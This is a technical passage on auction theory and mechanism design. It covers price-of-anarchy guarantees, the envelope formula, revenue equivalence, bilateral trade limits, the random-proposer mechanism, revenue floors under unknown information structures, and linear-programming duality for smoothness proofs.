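Suppose the bidders cooperate to divide the items well instead of acting strategically, but each knows only her own values and must tell the others about them. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira proved that for general values, any procedure that guarantees a fixed fraction of the optimum, however small, sometimes requires communication exponential in the number of items. Roughgarden then showed that the bidders could find an equilibrium of a simple auction with much less communication. If every equilibrium achieved at least, say, 1% of the optimum, the bidders could guarantee 1% by finding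 an equilibrium and dividing the items accordingly, which the first result rules out.

The result applies to approximate equilibria, in which no bidder could gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating, and it holds even if the bidders know each other's values. Choosing a different deviation therefore can't prove a better guarantee for simple auctions, because the bad equilibria exist.

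The same method shows how good simultaneous first-price auctions are when items are not complements. For subadditive values, these auctions guarantee half the optimum, and no simple auction can guarantee more. For complement-free values, the limit is 1 − 1/e, which simultaneous first-price auctions also attain. For values with diminishing returns, the method rules out only guarantees above about 82%, while the worst case for simultaneous first-price auctions is 63%. Roughgarden and colleagues list the best guarantee for that case as an open question.

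## Deviations that imitate another type

In the auctions so far, the rules were given, and the analyst looked for a bid that would have done well under them. Someone who is still choosing the rules cannot look for such a bid, because the rules determine which bids are possible. Under any rules, however, a bidder with one value can do whatever she would have done with a different value. The firm that built a reputation also imitated another type, but only in one particular game. In mechanism design, the study of how to choose rules for people with private information, the designer must choose rules that give no type a reason to imitate another.

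### Two imitations

Take any auction with independent values and any equilibrium of it. Let x(v) be a bidder's chance of winning when her value is v, and U(v) her expected payoff. If she acts as she would with value v′, she wins with probability x(v′) and pays what type v′ pays on average. Her payoff differs from that of type v′ only because each win is worth v − v′ more to her, so it is U(v′) + (v − v′) · x(v′). In equilibrium U(v) is at least this much. Type v′ has no reason to imitate type v either, and the two inequalities together give

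(v′ − v) · x(v) ≤ U(v′) − U(v) ≤ (v′ − v) · x(v′).

For example, suppose a bidder wins 30% of the time when her value is 60 and 50% of the time when it is 70. With a value of 70, she must earn at least 3 more on average than with 60, or she would bid as if her value were 60. She can earn at most 5 more, or she would bid as if her value were 70 when it is 60.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, drew two conclusions from these inequalities. If v′ is greater than v, the outer terms show that x(v′) is at least x(v), so under any rules a higher value never lowers a bidder's chance of winning. The inequalities also determine the payoffs almost completely. Suppose x(v) = v for values between 0 and 1. If we divide that range into ten equal steps and add up the inequalities, U(1) − U(0) must lie between 0.45 and 0.55. With a hundred steps, it must lie between 0.495 and 0.505. In the limit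 only one number remains:

U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ x(z) dz.

This is the envelope formula. When a bidder's value rises by a cent, she gains a cent each time she wins. Adjusting her bid adds almost nothing, because the old bid was already a best reply. *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* (Milgrom and Segal, 2002) shows that the formula doesn't depend on the form of the choices, so it applies to a single bid as well as to a plan for a long negotiation.

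Conversely, if x never falls as v rises, the designer can set payments so that the formula holds, and then no bidder gains by imitating another type. A bidder who imitates a lower type v′ gives up the area under x between v′ and v and gains (v − v′) · x(v′), which is no larger because x is at least x(v′) over that range. *The converse envelope theorem* (Sinander, 2019) extends this result to more abstract outcomes and applies it to selling information.

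### Why different auctions earn the same

Roughgarden and colleagues found the equilibrium of the first-price auction with two bidders, whose values are uniform on [0, 1], by letting a bidder act as if she had another value and optimizing over that value. The envelope formula gives the same equilibrium without the optimization. If the bidder with the higher value wins, a bidder with value v wins with probability x(v) = v. If a bidder with value 0 also earns nothing, the formula gives an expected utility of U(v) = v²/2. In a first-price auction, a bidder who wins with probability v and bids b has expected utility v(v − b). Setting this equal to v²/2 gives b = v/2.

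The same two facts can be used to solve other auction formats. In an all-pay auction, a bidder with value v always pays her bid b, so v² − b = v²/2 and she bids v²/2. In a second-price auction, a winner with value v pays her rival's value, which averages v/2. In all three auctions, a bidder with value v pays v²/2 on average, and the seller's expected revenue from the two bidders is 1/3.

Myerson's revenue-equivalence theorem states the general rule that the seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each case and on what each bidder would earn with her lowest possible value. Formats that allocate the item differently can therefore earn different revenues. For example, when one bidder's value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the other's between 0 and 2, a second-price auction with truthful bids earns 0.417 on average, while a first-price auction, which sometimes gives the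 item to the bidder who values it less, earns 0.459.

The formula also shows that letting low types win reduces the seller's revenue from higher types. If type v wins more often, every higher type must earn more, because each could imitate v. Suppose there is one bidder, whose value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. If the seller always gave her the item, she would claim a value near zero and pay almost nothing. A price of 50 raises his expected revenue to 25, the most he can get.

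In general, a win by type v brings the seller v minus the amount that win adds to the payoffs of higher types. For values uniform between 0 and 100, this is 2v − 100, which is negative below 50. With two such bidders, the best auction for the seller is therefore a second-price auction with a minimum price of 50. It earns 41.7 on average, compared with 33.3 without the minimum, even though the item goes unsold a quarter of the time.

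All this relies on independent values. Myerson's counterexample has two bidders with values of 10 or 100, each of whom thinks the other has the same value with probability 2/3. The item goes to a bidder with the highest value, and a winner who reports 100 pays 100. Anyone who reports 10 must also accept a side bet, which costs her 30 if the other reports 100 and pays her 15 if the other reports 10. (If both report 10, the winner's price of 10 comes out of her 15.)

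For a bidder whose value is 10, the bet is worth (2/3) · 15 − (1/3) · 30 = 0. A bidder with a value of 100 who reports 10 has different odds, and the bet costs her 15 on average, exactly what she would gain by getting the item cheaply. On average, neither type earns anything and the seller collects the full value of the item, 70. The envelope formula fails because an imitator no longer faces the same distribution of rivals as the type she imitates.

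### Why imitations are enough

The designer could choose among infinitely many games, with any number of rounds and any set of moves. The revelation principle reduces this choice to games in which each participant only reports her type. Any equilibrium of any game can be reproduced by a mediator who asks participants for their types and then makes the moves each would have made in that equilibrium. In the first-price auction with uniform values, the mediator would ask each bidder for her value and bid half of it for her.

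Honest reports are then an equilibrium, because a participant who gained by misreporting his type to the mediator would also have gained in the original game by what Myerson calls "lying to himself" and acting as the other type would. The only possible deviations in the new game are false reports, each of which imitates another type. A designer can therefore carry out any rule that satisfies the imitation inequalities and that everyone is willing to join. An outcome that no such rule produces is not an equilibrium outcome of any game.

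The principle preserves one equilibrium but does not exclude others. In the auction with side bets, both bidders always reporting 10 is also an equilibrium, in which the seller gives the item away and pays out 20.

### One buyer and one seller

A seller has an item that costs him c to give up, and a buyer values it at v. Each knows only their own number, and the two are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Trade is efficient whenever v exceeds c, and the expected gains from making every such trade are 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can make all of these trades, and only these, happen in equilibrium unless an outsider contributes money or someone takes part at an expected loss.

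Under efficient trade, a buyer with value v buys from every seller whose cost is below v, so x(v) = v and the envelope formula gives her at least v²/2. Her trades create expected gains of exactly v²/2, so she must receive all of them. Similarly, a seller with cost c sells with probability 1 − c and must earn at least (1 − c)²/2, which is all the expected gains from his trades. Averaged over types, each side must get at least 1/6, but trade creates only 1/6 in total, leaving a shortfall of at least 1/6.

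Hartline explains a simple way to give the buyer and the seller each the full gains from trade. The buyer pays the seller's cost c, and the seller receives the buyer's value v. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, each earns 0.5, and an outsider has to add the missing 0.5.

In that scheme the outsider's loss on a single trade can be nearly 1. Le, Hämäläinen and Barilla (2026), in *The fiscal limits of efficient trade*, look for efficient mechanisms that minimize the worst possible loss. For one buyer and one seller, the minimum equals the surplus in a competitive market with a continuum of traders, which is 1/4 for uniform types. One mechanism that achieves this charges the buyer the larger of c and ½, minus 1/8, and pays the seller the smaller of v and ½, plus 1/8. If v is 0.8 and c is 0.3, the buyer pays 0.375, the seller receives 0.625 and the outsider loses 0.25. Small payments still change hands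 when they don't trade, so a trader can sometimes lose money, but not on average. The outsider's average loss is still 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers any two distributions with positive density on intervals that overlap. Its conclusion can fail if there are gaps between types. In their example, the seller's cost is 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is 0 or 3, each equally likely, and a fixed price of 2 is efficient. A buyer with value 3 could imitate only a buyer with value 0, who never trades, so the imitation inequality requires only that her payoff be nonnegative. With a continuum of types in between, she could imitate a buyer with value 2.9, who could imitate one with value 2.8, and so on, and these small payoff requirements add up.

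The same accounting gives the best result possible without a subsidy. With uniform types, a trade between v and c adds to the payoffs of the fraction 1 − v of buyers with higher values and the fraction c of sellers with lower costs. Across completed trades, the gains v − c must therefore average at least as much as 1 − v + c, which means the average gap between v and c must be at least ½. Efficient trades have an average gap of only 1/3, so full efficiency requires a subsidy.

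The cheapest way to raise the average is to give up the trades with the smallest gaps. If only gaps above k lead to trade, the average is k + (1 − k)/3, which reaches ½ at k = ¼. The expected gains are then

∫ d(1 − d) dd from ¼ to 1 = 9/64,

or about 0.141, which is 84% of 1/6.

An ordinary bargaining game can reach this maximum. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the average of the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which the seller names 2c/3 + 1/4 and the buyer names 2v/3 + 1/12, so they trade exactly when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. By the revelation principle, no other bargaining rules, even ones that allow more haggling, could produce higher expected gains.

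### A randomly chosen proposer

Someone has to solve for that mechanism to use it, or for a good equilibrium to prove that a game has one, and this is often hard with other distributions. A simpler rule is to toss a coin and let the winner make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. With uniform types, a seller who proposes asks for (1 + c)/2 and earns 1/12 on average, while the buyer earns 1/24. The case where the buyer proposes is symmetric, so the expected total is 1/8 either way, or 89% of the best feasible gains.

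We can bound the expected gains from trade without working out the proposers' equilibrium offers. The seller could deviate by asking for c + ¼. The buyer would accept whenever v is at least c + ¼, so the same trades would occur as in the best mechanism. At each value, the buyer would then have the same chance of trading as in that mechanism, and by the envelope formula the same payoff. The seller's payoff would therefore also be the same, 9/128. In equilibrium a proposing seller earns at least this much, and so does a proposing buyer, who could offer v − ¼. Each side proposes half the time, so the expected gains are at least 9/128, half of the best feasible 9/64.

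The guarantee of one half holds for any independent distributions. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) credits the short proof to Ilya Segal. No mechanism gives the seller or the buyer a higher expected profit than their best take-it-or-leave-it offer, so the profits each would earn by proposing add up to at least the total gains of any feasible mechanism. Brüstle, Cai, Wu and Zhao had proved the result earlier with a much longer linear programming argument.

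The bound can't be improved. Suppose the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is at least z with probability 1/z, for z from 1 up to 1,000. Every price in this range earns the seller 1 on average, and after a tiny change in the distribution he strictly prefers 1,000, at which he almost never sells. If the seller proposes, the average gains from trade are about 1. If the buyer proposes, she offers 0 and they always trade, so the average gains are 7.9. The average of the two cases is 56% of the optimum, and it approaches one half as the upper limit grows.

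### Measured against efficient trade

A guarantee relative to efficient trade is harder to prove, because even the best feasible mechanism falls short of efficient trade. For several decades nobody knew whether choosing the proposer at random always achieves some fixed fraction of all the gains from trade. Deng, Mao, Sivan and Wang proved in 2022 that the fraction is at least 0.12. Hartline's review reports a simple proof of 1/4 and the current best guarantee, 1/e (about 37%), from 2026.

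*A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline and Wang, 2025) proves the 1/4 bound using one deviation for each side. Fix the buyer's value v, and let F(p) be the probability that the seller's cost c is at most p. The gain v − c is the length of the price range from c to v, so the expected gains from efficient trade are the sum of F(p) over all prices p up to v. The proof splits this sum at the price b where F(b) is half of F(v).

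For prices above b, F(p) is at most 2F(b), so this part of the sum is at most 2(v − b) · F(b). A proposing buyer who offers b earns (v − b) · F(b), which is at least half of that part of the sum.

For prices below b, consider a seller who ranks himself by cost among all possible sellers, doubles his rank and asks for the cost of the seller at the doubled rank. With uniform costs, a seller with cost c asks for 2c. For any price p below b, his cost is below p and his asking price is above it with probability F(p) − F(p)/2 = F(p)/2, and in these cases the buyer accepts. He therefore earns at least half of the lower part.

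If v is 0.8 and costs are uniform, b is 0.4 and the expected gains from efficient trade are 0.32, of which 0.24 lie above b and 0.08 below. The buyer's deviation earns 0.16 and the seller's earns 0.08, so each earns at least half of its part. Together, the two deviations always earn at least half of the efficient gains, and since each side proposes half the time, the bound is one quarter of those gains. The seller can make his deviation without knowing v. If v and c were correlated, the distribution F would depend on v, and the argument would fail.

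As with the bids in a first-price auction, a more refined deviation gives a better bound. If the seller multiplies his rank by about 3.14 instead of 2 and the buyer's best offer is compared with all prices at once, the guarantee rises to 0.318, a bound Fei found in 2022. Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*, proved a guarantee of 1/e by shrinking the buyer's and seller's ranks by two random factors whose product is always 1/e and calculating what the resulting prices would earn. Their theorem also covers markets with many buyers and sellers, in which some trades may exclude others, and 1/e is exact for these markets.

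For a single buyer and seller, the exact worst case for a random proposer is still unknown. Babaioff and colleagues constructed distributions for which choosing the proposer at random achieves less than 49.5% of the efficient gains. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) lowered the figure to 43.7%, so the worst case lies between 36.8% and 43.7%. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proved that the best feasible mechanism always achieves at least half of the efficient gains, and hardly more for some distributions.

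*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses a proposer's deviation in a setting where the traders have private information about the item's quality. It obtains the same bound whether the seller or the buyer proposes.

### Every mechanism, or one

Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 9/64 applies to every possible set of rules, because imitation is possible under all of them. For the same reason, the imitation inequalities can't exclude a bad equilibrium of a particular game. In the game where both sides name a price, another equilibrium has every seller name 1 and every buyer name 0. They never trade, and a buyer who wanted to trade would have to name 1 and pay 1. Since all types on each side act alike, no one gains or loses by imitating another type, and every imitation inequality holds with zero on both sides.

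Proving a guarantee for all equilibria of a game requires a deviation that the game allows, whether or not any type uses it in equilibrium. A proposing seller can ask for c + ¼, although in equilibrium he asks for (1 + c)/2, and a bidder in a first-price auction can bid half her value whatever anyone else does. Such a proof covers only games with a similar deviation. The naming game has none, because naming a price achieves nothing if the other side ignores it.

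The revelation principle assumes that the designer knows the distributions of types, since the mediator needs them to work out what each participant would have done. An online marketplace may have to use the same rules for millions of different items. Hartline shows that a single set of rules can't guarantee any positive fraction of even the best feasible gains if it must make honest reports an equilibrium for every pair of distributions, without subsidies or expected losses for the traders.

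Such rules must work even when the traders' types are certain, so honesty must be a best reply to each possible report by the other side. Suppose trade has probability at least ρ > 0 whenever v exceeds c, and take a pair of types for which the probability is exactly ρ. The buyer could report a value just above c. She would still trade with probability at least ρ, at an average price per trade no higher than her report, so honesty must earn her at least ρ(v − c). By the same argument, the seller must also earn at least ρ(v − c). Together they must earn at least 2ρ(v − c), but their trade creates only ρ(v − c).

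The random-proposer rule avoids this problem because nobody reports a type. The proposer knows the other side's distribution and uses it to choose a price, so the rule guarantees half of the best feasible gains even though the designer knows neither distribution.

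## Revenue floors that hold whatever the bidders know

In the auctions so far, each bidder knew what an item was worth to her. An oil field or a financial asset has a common value, meaning it is worth about the same to whoever buys it, and each bidder often has only partial information about that value. The seller's revenue then depends on what each bidder knows, which the seller may have no way to find out.

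Suppose two bidders compete in a first-price auction for an item whose common value v is uniform between 0 and 1. If both know v, or both know only its distribution, they bid the price up to the item's expected value and the seller earns 1/2 on average. If one bidder knows v and the other knows only its distribution, the informed bidder bids v/2, the other bids a random amount between 0 and 1/2, and the seller earns 1/3 on average.

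In *First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures*, Bergemann, Brooks and Morris summarize their 2017 result on how much lower revenue can go. In this example, revenue is never below 1/6, whatever the bidders know and whichever equilibrium they play. The proof uses a single family of deviations.

### Raising every low bid to b

A bidder "uniformly deviates up to b" if she bids b whenever she would have bid less than b, and otherwise keeps her original bid. She can do this whatever she knows, because the deviation depends only on the bid she was about to make.

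The analyst can work out what the deviation earns from the value and the winning bid alone. If the winning bid would have been below b, the deviator now wins and pays b. If it would have been above b, nothing changes, because she either was already winning with a bid above b or still loses with a bid of b. By contrast, a deviation to a fixed bid of b wins or loses depending on the highest rival bid, so the analyst would also need to know that bid when it was a losing one.

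Suppose for now that the winning bid β(v) rises with the value. A deviation up to β(x) then changes the outcome only if v is below x, and in those cases it earns the deviator

∫₀ˣ (v − β(x)) dv = x²/2 − xβ(x).

In equilibrium, the two bidders together earn x²/2 − ∫₀ˣ β(v) dv from the same cases. Adding their two equilibrium inequalities gives 2 · (x²/2 − xβ(x)) ≤ x²/2 − ∫₀ˣ β(v) dv, or

2xβ(x) ≥ x²/2 + ∫₀ˣ β(v) dv.

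The lowest winning bids that satisfy this for every x are β(v) = v/3, for which both sides equal 2x²/3. To show that nothing lower is possible, we start with the fact that bids are not negative, so the right-hand side is at least x²/2 and β(x) is at least x/4. Putting this bound back into the integral raises it to 5x/16, and repeating the step brings it as close as we like to x/3, much as alternating bounds did in the bargaining game. Expected revenue is therefore at least the average of v/3, which is 1/6.

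The winning bid may be random and need not rise with the value. But the deviator's extra wins are worth least to her when low winning bids go with low values, so this pairing makes the deviation least attractive and allows the lowest bids.

The argument bounds the distribution of winning bids as well as the average. For example, no more than 30% of auctions have a winning bid of 0.1 or less. An analyst who saw such bids in half of auctions could conclude, without knowing anything about the bidders' information, that the values were not uniform between 0 and 1 or that the bidders were not in equilibrium.

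### The information that attains the floor

Suppose each of two bidders sees an independent private signal that is at most s with probability √s, and the item's value is the higher signal. Both signals are at most s with probability √s · √s = s, so the value is uniform, as required. In equilibrium each bidder bids a third of her signal, so the winning bid is v/3 and expected revenue is exactly 1/6.

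A bidder with a signal of 0.25 bids 0.083. She wins half the time, and the item is then worth exactly 0.25, so she earns 0.083 on average. If she bid 1/3, she would always win an item worth 0.417 on average given her signal, so she would again earn 0.083. Every bid in between earns the same, so the proof's inequalities for upward deviations all hold with equality. A lower bid earns less. Whenever she wins with one, the item is worth exactly her signal, so she loses by underbidding just as she would if her signal were her private value.

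She bids so little because if she wins, she learns that the item is worth only 0.25, not the 0.417 she expected before the auction.

Bergemann and colleagues point out that the seller would do better here with a posted price that every bidder accepts. Even a bidder with a signal of 0 expects the item to be worth 1/3, so a price of 1/3 always sells and doubles the revenue. But a posted price is a poor choice for a seller who doesn't know the bidders' information. If bidders learned only whether the item was worth more than 0.66, they would expect a value of 0.33 when it was not and refuse to buy, and the seller would earn about 0.11 on average. Similar information limits the revenue from any posted price, and none can guarantee more than 1/8.

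### Values that differ between bidders

Suppose each of N bidders, whose values may differ, considers the uniform deviation up to b. If the winning bid p was below b, the original winner pays b − p more by deviating, while each of the other bidders gains her own value minus b. Averaged over all such cases, these changes add up to at most zero across bidders.

The losers' values add up to the least if the bidder with the highest value wins. The floor therefore depends on the average value of the other N − 1 bidders. If Q(w) is the probability that this average is at most w, the lowest winning bid is

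β(w) = Q(w)^(−(N−1)/N) · ∫ x · ((N − 1)/N) · Q(x)^(−1/N) dQ(x), taken over x up to w.

For two bidders with a uniform common value, Q(w) = w and the formula again gives w/3. For any distribution of values, the winning bid in every equilibrium exceeds any given amount with at least the probability the formula implies. If the distribution is symmetric across bidders, some information structure attains this floor exactly. In that structure, the bidders again have independent signals, and the bidder with the highest value receives the highest signal, which equals the average losing value.

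Suppose two bidders have independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1. If each knows her own value and nothing more, the seller earns 1/3. But if they may know less about their own values and more about each other's, the formula gives a floor of 5/3 − π/2, or about 0.096.

The 63% welfare guarantee also fails in this setting, because a bidder cannot bid half of a value she doesn't know. Suppose each bidder learns only her rival's value and bids half of it. (The summary by Bergemann and colleagues has her bidding all of it, but then the winner would always lose money.) Her rival bids half of her value, so any bid b up to 1/2 wins when her value is below 2b. The item is then worth b to her on average, so every such bid earns zero on average, and higher bids lose money. This is therefore an equilibrium, and the item always goes to the bidder who values it less. Welfare is 1/3, half the optimum.

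### Bidders who compare only fixed bids

Any information structure together with an equilibrium amounts to a mediator who knows the values and privately recommends a bid to each bidder. The floor of 1/6 assumes that no bidder can gain by replacing any recommended bid with another. Software that learns to bid may satisfy only a weaker condition, that it would not have done better by always making the same fixed bid.

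Zhang (2026), in *Coarse Revenue Guarantee in First Price Auction and Beyond*, calculates the floor under that condition for bidders with a common value. In the worst case all bidders submit the same bid, because any other outcome can be replaced by one in which everyone bids the highest bid among a randomly chosen bidder's rivals. Deviating to a fixed bid then earns what the same deviation earned the average bidder before, and the price is no higher. With two bidders and a common value v uniform on [0, 1], both bid zero in the worst case if v is below 0.673, and (v² − 0.673²)/(2v) otherwise. The seller earns 0.047 on average.

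Each bidder earns 0.226 in this outcome. A fixed bid just above zero would win whenever v is below 0.673 and earn the same 0.226, so she has no regret about fixed bids. But half of her payoff comes from bids above zero, and a fixed low bid would lose that half. The uniform deviation raises only her zero bids, so it keeps that half and would increase her payoff to 0.34. The floor of 1/6 therefore also covers bidders who learn, provided they have no regret about rules of the form "raise every bid below b to b".

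The two floors move closer together as the number of bidders grows. This is how they compare for a common value uniform between 0 and 1:

| Bidders | Floor in equilibrium, for any information | Floor if bidders have no regret about fixed bids |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.145 |
| 10 | 0.237 | 0.192 |
| 100 | 0.249 | 0.242 |

Both floors approach 1/4, which is only half the expected value. Zhang shows that a reserve price (a minimum bid) can help when there are few bidders. With two bidders, a reserve of about 0.148 raises the second floor from 0.047 to 0.106, although in the worst case the item goes unsold 62% of the time. A reserve of 1/2 or more guarantees no revenue, because everyone staying out is then an equilibrium. In a second-price auction the floor is zero under either condition, because one bidder can keep the others out with a high bid that she never has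 to pay.

If bidders know each other's values, ruling out more kinds of regret restores much higher revenue. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) studies bidders who could not have done better under any rule that replaces each of their bids with another. When bids come in steps of 1/k, these bidders pay at least the second-highest value, less a few steps. If some regret remains, the bound falls by that regret times a factor that can grow faster than any fixed power of k, so with fine steps the regret has to be tiny for the bound to be useful.

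### Revenue as a share of the best possible

A floor such as 1/6 is an amount of money for one given distribution of values. *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (Hartline, Hoy and Taggart, 2014) instead compares first-price revenue with what the best auction for the same distributions would earn. Its bounds hold for a wide class of distributions, but each bidder must know her own value, and values must be independent.

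The welfare proof does not directly give a revenue bound. It shows that a bidder's payoff plus her expected critical bid is at least 63% of her value. Both count towards welfare, but only the critical bid contributes to revenue, and bidders want to pay as little as possible. For example, a bidder without rivals in a first-price auction bids zero and wins, so welfare is optimal but revenue is zero.

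The proof therefore uses a bidder's virtual value, Myerson's measure of how much her winning adds to the seller's revenue after subtracting the payoffs it adds to higher types. The virtual value never exceeds her value v, and the seller's expected revenue equals the average virtual value of the winner.

Take the bidder who would win the best auction. Let φ be her virtual value, x her chance of winning in the first-price equilibrium, and T her expected critical bid. Her payoff is at most xv, so xv + T ≥ 0.632v. This means that T covers whatever part of the 63% her own wins do not. Since φ is smaller than v, the part left to cover is smaller too, and

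xφ + T ≥ 0.632φ.

T is at most the revenue. If no bidder with a negative virtual value ever wins, the bidders' xφ terms add up, on average, to the revenue. Twice the revenue is then at least 63.2% of the optimum, so the seller is guaranteed at least 31.6% of it.

The last step would fail if bidders with negative virtual values won, because their wins reduce revenue. If virtual values rise with values, a condition called regularity, the seller can prevent such wins by setting each bidder's reserve price where her virtual value is zero. But a bidder may now lose because of her own reserve, and then her critical bid brings the seller nothing. The proof still works because it uses xv instead of her payoff, and the difference, her expected payment, is enough to cover the part of the critical bid that comes from the reserve.

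Competition can replace reserves. In the earlier example of two bidders with values between 0 and 100, negative virtual values cost the seller a fifth of what he would earn with a reserve of 50. Hartline and colleagues extend a theorem of Bulow and Klemperer to show that this loss is never more than half if each bidder has at least one rival with the same distribution. The seller is then guaranteed 21% of the best possible revenue. One of their theorems gives only 16% because it applies the factor of two to both terms in the inequality. In all-pay auctions under the same condition, the guarantee is one sixth.

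In the paper's worst example, a first-price auction with reserves earns about half the optimum. One bidder's value is always 1. The other's is at least z with probability 1/z, for z from 1 to 1,000, and her reserve is 1. Both bid 1, the second bidder wins the tie, and the auction earns 1. The best auction would offer the item to the second bidder at 1,000 and sell it to the first for 1 if she refused, which earns almost 2. The true worst case therefore lies between 31.6% and 50% of the optimum.

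Whether an amount or a share is the better guarantee depends on how much the seller already knows. Hartline's example is a single buyer whose value could be anything from 1 to 100. A price of 1 always earns 1, the highest revenue that any price can guarantee, but that may be only 1% of what the buyer would have paid. A suitable random price always earns 17.8% of her value on average, which may be as little as 0.178. In the common-value example the distribution is given, so the amount at stake cannot shrink towards zero and a floor stated in money is informative.

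### Auctions designed for the worst information

The first-price auction has the highest floor among the standard formats, but a seller who can choose any rules may do better. Du (2018), in *Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation*, constructed an auction whose guaranteed revenue approaches the item's expected value as the number of bidders grows. In the uniform example, the first-price floor stays below half of that value. Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, then found the best guarantee for any number of bidders. With two bidders and a uniform value, the guarantee is 0.28, or 56% of the expected value, compared with 33% for the first-price auction.

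Their design is a proportional auction. Each bidder submits a number, which works like a demand for a quantity of the good. In simple cases, the seller meets all the demands if the total is less than the supply, and otherwise rations the good in proportion to the bids. The price per unit depends only on the total. (For an indivisible item, a share is a probability of getting it.)

The lower bound comes from a deviation in which each bidder raises her bid very slightly. Brooks and Du choose the rules so that, for every value v and every combination of bids,

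revenue + the rate at which the bidders would gain by raising their bids ≥ λ(v),

where λ(v) depends only on the value. In equilibrium no bidder gains by raising her bid, so on average the second term is not positive and revenue is at least the average of λ(v). A smooth auction satisfies a similar inequality, but there the analyst looks for a deviation that suits the rules. Here the deviation is fixed and the rules are designed around it.

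To prove that no auction can guarantee more, Brooks and Du construct the worst information for the seller. The bidders' signals are independent, and the expected value of the item depends only on their sum. Every bidder then has the same virtual value, so the seller gains nothing by favouring one over another. When the signals are low, they are noisy enough to make the seller indifferent between selling and keeping the item. No auction earns more than 0.28 under this information. A posted price of 0.28 earns this amount, but only the proportional auction guarantees it when the information changes. If the seller had to sell every time, the best guarantee would be 0.25.

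Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, extend this two-sided method to a general theory. They define the guarantee of a mechanism as its worst performance over all information structures and equilibria, and the potential of an information structure as the best performance over all mechanisms and equilibria under that structure. If a mechanism's guarantee equals the potential of some information structure, no mechanism has a higher guarantee and no information structure has a lower potential.

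The approach assumes that the seller knows nothing about the bidders' information, while the bidders all know how it was generated. Brooks and Du argue that the seller could not fully learn this by asking them, because the information structure is an approximate description of behaviour that real bidders cannot completely put into words. They regard the seller's complete ignorance as a benchmark that is as extreme as perfect knowledge.

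## Finding the best deviation, and where the method fails

In the proofs so far, someone had to think of a good deviation. For a single game with finitely many outcomes, a computer can find one, because the worst coarse correlated equilibrium is the solution of a linear program.

The unknowns are probabilities σ(s), one for each outcome s. The program maximizes the expected total cost, subject to one equilibrium inequality for each player i and each fixed alternative s′ᵢ:

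Σₛ σ(s) · [Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with one unknown for each constraint of the original. Here the dual's unknowns are a number p and a weight z(i, s′ᵢ) ≥ 0 for each deviation. It looks for the smallest p for which some choice of weights satisfies, at every outcome s,

C(s) ≤ p · C(s\*) + Σ z(i, s′ᵢ) · [Cᵢ(s) − Cᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)],

where s\* is an optimal outcome. Averaged over an equilibrium, every term in the sum is at most zero, so the expected cost is at most p times the optimum. Any weights that satisfy the inequality therefore prove a bound, and the size of a weight shows how much the proof relies on that deviation. By the duality theorem of linear programming, the smallest p equals the ratio at the worst equilibrium. For any finite game, then, some weighted sum of equilibrium inequalities proves the exact bound for coarse correlated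 equilibria.

Nadav and Roughgarden's *The Limits of Smoothness* uses this connection to identify the distributions that smoothness proofs bound. Such a proof gives the same weight, 1/(1 − μ), to every player's move to s\*ᵢ, and no weight to any other move. The best bound it can give is exact for a larger set of distributions than the coarse correlated equilibria. In this set, some players may regret not having always played s\*ᵢ, as long as all the players' regrets add up to at most zero.

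### Two players and two links

Two players each choose link A or link B, and each player's cost is the number of players on her link. In a pure equilibrium they take different links, and the total cost is 2, which is optimal. If each player chooses her link by tossing her own fair coin, they are in a mixed equilibrium with an expected total cost of 3.

Suppose a proof uses the optimal outcome in which player 1 takes link A and player 2 takes link B. For each outcome, the table shows the sum of the costs the two players would incur if each moved alone, either to her link in that optimum or to a random link.

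| Player 1, player 2 | Total cost | Sum after moving to A, B | Sum after moving to a random link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| B, A | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| A, A | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B, B | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Smoothness requires each entry in the third column to be at most 2λ plus μ times the entry in the second column of the same row. The second row therefore requires λ + μ ≥ 2. If μ may not be negative, the best choice is λ = 2 and μ = 0, which gives a bound of 2. This bound is useless because no outcome costs more than twice the optimum.

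A negative μ gives a better bound because the deviations have a higher cost when the players have swapped links than when they share one. With λ = 5/2 and μ = −1/2, the second, third and fourth rows hold with equality, and the bound is (5/2)/(3/2) = 5/3.

No proof that uses only deviations to this optimum can give a better bound. Suppose a mediator picks one of the last three rows at random. Each player's average cost is 5/3, and it would still be 5/3 if she always used her link in the optimum. If she always used the other link, it would be only 4/3. A proof that doesn't use deviations to the other link cannot exclude this distribution.

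The random deviation picks each link with probability ½. The two players' expected costs from deviating this way sum to 3 at every outcome, so the expected total cost in any coarse correlated equilibrium is at most 3, which is 3/2 of the optimum. In the dual, this proof puts a weight of ½ on each of the four deviations. The bound is exact because it is attained by the equilibrium in which each player independently tosses a fair coin to choose a link.

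When players differ, their deviations may also deserve different weights. In an example from Nadav and Roughgarden, two jobs with weights 2 and 1 each choose one of two machines. The first machine's delay equals its load, and the second's is 1, 2 or 4 at loads of 1, 2 or 3. (I leave out a tiny extra delay in the original.)

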